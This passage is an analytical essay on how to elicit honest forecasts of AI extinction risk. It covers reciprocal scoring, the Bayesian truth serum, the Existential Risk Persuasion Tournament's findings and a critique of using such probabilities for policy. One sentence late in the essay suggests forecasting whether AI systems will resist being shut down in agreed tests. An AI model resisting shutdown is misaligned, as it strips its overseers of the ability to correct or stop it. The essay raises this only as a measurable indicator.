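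In their first test, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes for accuracy and another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments. A control group entered a lottery. On the main measure, the median participant was more accurate than the control group's average by 0.52 standard deviations in the matching group, 0.53 in the accuracy group and 0.34 in the control group itself. On a second measure, which also covered the ranges people gave, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

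This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the group rewarded for matching them was predicting forecasts tied to real outcomes. For extinction, the two groups would be predicting each other, and neither group's forecasts would be scored against an outcome.

The second test came closer to that situation. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19, and earned bonuses for matching the other team. Their rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their median forecast for total deaths in 2020 was too low, at about 280,000 compared with the almost 379,000 reported. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of the 19 who answered said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact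 belief. They estimated the average difference at 15%.

### When matching others means herding

The running example shows why a forecaster might do this. The prior mean for growth is 2%, her signal is 4% and her honest forecast is 3%. She expects other forecasters' signals to average 3% too, but those forecasters, like her, will give half the weight to the prior, so she expects their honest forecasts to average 2.5%.

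| What she is rewarded for | Her forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 |
| Accuracy and matching equally, when everyone has the same incentives | 2.67 |
| Matching, if the others are honest | 2.5 |
| Matching, if the others also care only about matching | 2 |

Karger and colleagues argue mathematically that forecasters under reciprocal scoring will report their best estimates, but the argument assumes that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand, so there is no prior to herd toward. With an informative prior, reciprocal scoring is the same as Gemmi and Valchev's model with a negative λ, in which forecasters gain by staying close to the consensus.

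Priors about extinction are strong. An expert who believes the probability is 10% but expects the other group's median to be 1% earns most by reporting 1%. If she cares about accuracy as much as the prize, she reports 5.5%.

Karger and colleagues recognise that private information causes this problem and recommend large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help with facts people can look up, but they help less when people have read the same articles and interpret them differently, as economists with different models do.

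Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for agreement, which may already help their reputations. But an expert who would otherwise try to sound reasonable to her employer has to predict the forecasts of a panel of careful strangers instead. That is an improvement if the panel's expectations are better founded than the employer's.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) pays for honesty without paying for agreement. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. An answer then scores

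ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn a positive score, even if only a minority gives them. A second payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Suppose a confidential survey asks researchers whether the chance of AI extinction is at least 10%. They all know that either 60% or 20% of the field believes it is, and they initially think the two equally likely. A researcher who believes it herself takes her own belief as evidence for the 60% figure, and predicts that 50% of the field will say yes. One who doesn't believe it predicts 33%.

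| Answer | Score if 60% say yes | Score if 20% say yes | Average a worried researcher expects | Average an unworried researcher expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.34 | −0.59 | +0.11 | −0.28 |
| No | −0.34 | +0.24 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

Both researchers do best by telling the truth. The worried one knows that unworried colleagues will predict a low share of "yes" answers and lower the average prediction, so she expects "yes" to be more common than predicted. The unworried one expects the same of "no".

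The method needs many respondents, who must share the same prior about the field and expect one another to be honest. The shared prior is the doubtful assumption. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people strongly convinced of the danger from AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of that danger. A worried researcher who knew about this tendency might expect 20% of respondents to say yes, but expect their average prediction of that share to be 30%. She would then score −0.41 for saying yes and +0.13 for saying no, so she would do better to hide her worry.

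*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which didn't exist. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the nonexistent items, and paying participants by score made their answers more truthful. But people know whether they recognise a brand, whereas a researcher may have no settled probability of extinction to report.

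The truth serum also measures only what a field believes, which may be wrong. If the answers are public, the payment has to matter more to a respondent than the answer's effect on her reputation.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to elicit extinction probabilities with incentives ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, recruited 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts, explained them and debated them in teams. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

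According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind this design was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups closer to agreement. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, median (AI experts only) | 3% | 0.38% |
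| The same, middle half of answers | 0.25% to 12% | about 0% to 1% |
| Extinction from any cause by 2100, median | 6% | 1% |
| Had attended an effective altruism meetup | 42% | 9% |
| Dropped out | 51% | 19% |

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. The last two rows come from readers' comments on the announcement. One of those comments quotes the meetup figures from the tournament report.

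Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. Someone whose view is close to the typical one can predict others well just by assuming they agree with her, so this result may not be a sign that the lower probabilities are better, though a believer in reciprocal scoring might take it as one.

The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 shorter-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability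 of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

None of this settles who is right about extinction. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk.

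### Could reputation explain the gap?

Changing how an unscored probability is elicited could in principle reduce the distortion from reputation. An expert who works on AI risk may lose standing among colleagues if she says the danger is tiny. A superforecaster has a record to protect, and a low forecast of extinction is safe because nobody would be left to mark it wrong. These incentives would push experts' forecasts up and superforecasters' forecasts down.

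But the tournament gave participants little chance to impress anyone. One recalled that his dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. The experts also gave higher forecasts than the superforecasters for AI benchmarks, where the institute would later check the forecasts against results and expose any exaggeration, and the experts proved more accurate. So their disagreement with the superforecasters was probably at least partly sincere.

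Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. An AI researcher's career hardly depends on the danger of nuclear war, so the pattern looks more like a general difference in outlook than a wish to promote one's own subject. It could still reflect a wish to fit in with people who worry about all these risks.

Selection could produce much of the gap between experts and superforecasters, even if nobody shaded their forecasts to protect their reputation. Experts were nearly five times as likely as superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup. One commenter on the institute's announcement argues that spending months debating the end of the world is a more normal hobby for superforecasters than for professors, so the professors who agreed to take part were probably unusually open to strange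 ideas.

The failure to converge is harder to interpret. Forecasters eager to please the other side would have moved toward it. But forecasters could also have stayed put to protect their reputations, like the manager in Prendergast and Stole's model, who won't change course because a change would make him look slow. One participant suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Others blamed the format, in which feedback could take more than a week to arrive.

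Karger and colleagues (2025) offer the best evidence that the lack of a future score affected forecasts. People strongly convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. That would be a sincere error, but deliberate exaggeration would produce the same pattern, as would an honest belief that AI will be harmless for a decade and dangerous after that.

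### Anonymity and a second number

Anonymity removes the reputational incentive more directly than either scoring method does, provided that respondents don't copy a number they have already published, as economists seem to. But it gives nobody a reason to think hard. In the first test of reciprocal scoring, the control group had no reward for accuracy. Its median member spent 37 minutes on the survey, compared with 44 in the matching group, and was less accurate. Combining confidential answers with payment by the truth serum would address both reputation and lack of effort, if respondents trusted the promise of confidentiality.

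A forecaster who has to speak publicly could publish two numbers, as Geoffrey Hinton did when he gave his own estimate and one adjusted for other people's opinions. Publishing both makes it a little harder to distort just one. In the growth example, an honest forecaster would publish her signal of 4 and her forecast of 3, and readers could infer that she gives her own evidence half the weight. If she published 4 and 2.5 instead, they would infer that she gives it only a quarter, and her information would look worse than it is.

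She could avoid the admission by shading both numbers, to 3 and 2.5, so the second number doesn't remove the incentive to conform. It mainly stops readers from counting the consensus twice. It may also make an unusual view less embarrassing to state, because the adjusted figure beside it shows that she has listened to other people.

### Scoring what can be scored

Researchers can also ask worried and unworried experts for forecasts that can be scored soon, and treat the scores as evidence about whose view of AI is more accurate. Reputation then encourages honest answers, at least to the near-term questions, because an expert who exaggerates will be publicly wrong.

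The two sides have to disagree about the near-term events, however. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. If the worried side gives an event a 60% chance and the sceptics give it 50%, and the event happens, the odds that the worried side has the more accurate view rise by a factor of only 1.2. Starting from even odds, it would take 13 such independent events in a row to reach ten to one.

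Even a side with clearly better forecasts of AI progress might be wrong about extinction, which also depends on whether people can control the systems they build. A useful indicator would concern control directly, such as whether AI systems will resist being shut down in tests both sides agreed on beforehand. Even then, an expert could forecast every indicator honestly and still choose her extinction probability to suit her audience.

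### Paying the worried party first

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect her winnings, but the bet could be structured as a loan. She would receive the money now and repay it with interest only if humanity still exists in ten years.

She needs to spend the money before the repayment date for this to be attractive. Suppose she does, and would otherwise be willing to borrow at 4% a year. If she believes that extinction within ten years has probability *p*, the highest rate *r* she should accept satisfies

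(1 + r)¹⁰ = 1.04¹⁰ / (1 − p)

| Her probability of extinction within ten years | Highest rate worth paying |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 11.5% |

She and a lender who puts the probability at 1% could both gain from a loan at 4.6%. Unlike a stated probability, the loan costs her money if she doesn't believe what she says.

It is still an imprecise measure. A person who puts the risk at 10% would accept an interest rate only one percentage point higher than a person who puts it at 1%, and people accept higher rates for many ordinary reasons, such as impatience or an urgent home repair. Someone who expects AI to make her rich, or to make money worthless, would also want to borrow now and repay later, without expecting extinction. The lender also has to worry about whether she will be able to repay.

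Reputation can also distort the forecast again if the loan is public, because a forecaster who bets $100 on the end of the world may get far more than $100 worth of attention. A large private loan would be better evidence of her belief, but the public would learn nothing from it.

### Is any such number fit for policy?

All these methods assume forecasters have a belief worth eliciting. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can point to similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing resembles extinction by AI. She can derive it from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Or she can offer her own judgment, which they call a feeling dressed up as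 a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tournament as evidence. The 75th-percentile AI expert's forecast and the 25th-percentile superforecaster's differed by a factor of at least 100, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the forecasters' written explanations read like anyone else's speculation about superintelligence.

A good record on other questions doesn't help much, in their view, because it can't show whether someone overstates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never says less than 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that she is worse under the squared penalty. If they forecast the same events, about 100,000 would be enough. Roughly 1,000 of those events would have a true probability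 below 1%, and about five of these would happen, while her forecasts would imply ten. But the tournament has resolved only 38 questions, so the objection stands.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked in some settings, but they don't think it avoids either problem. They add that the tournament's published medians could now become a focal point. A forecaster who wants to match the next panel can repeat 3% or 0.38% without thinking about AI at all.

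Their argument that an uncertain forecaster should report the high end of her range under the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule, is weaker. They reason that this score penalizes underestimates of rare events very severely, but her best report is still the average. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, she should report about 5%, which is also her honest probability.

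The usual reply is that governments act on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. If a catastrophe is valued at $100 trillion, a $10 billion safety measure that would halve its chance is worth adopting when that chance is above 0.02%. The superforecasters' and AI experts' medians for AI extinction are both well above that, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the measure costs $1 trillion, the threshold is 2%, which lies between the two medians. A minister who rejects the measure because of its cost is acting as though the experts' median were too high.

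In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue that better forecasts would be worth having even if the gains were modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead, because so many lives are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasting as research or as a guide for private companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection concerns what a government may impose on people who disagree. They give the example of restrictions on releasing AI models openly, which would impose large losses on some companies and users. Those people are entitled to an explanation, and "the median forecaster said 3%" doesn't give them one. The minister who rejects the measure has no better explanation for acting as though the probability were below 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that she doesn't need one, because the burden of proof falls on whoever wants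 to restrict other people's freedom.
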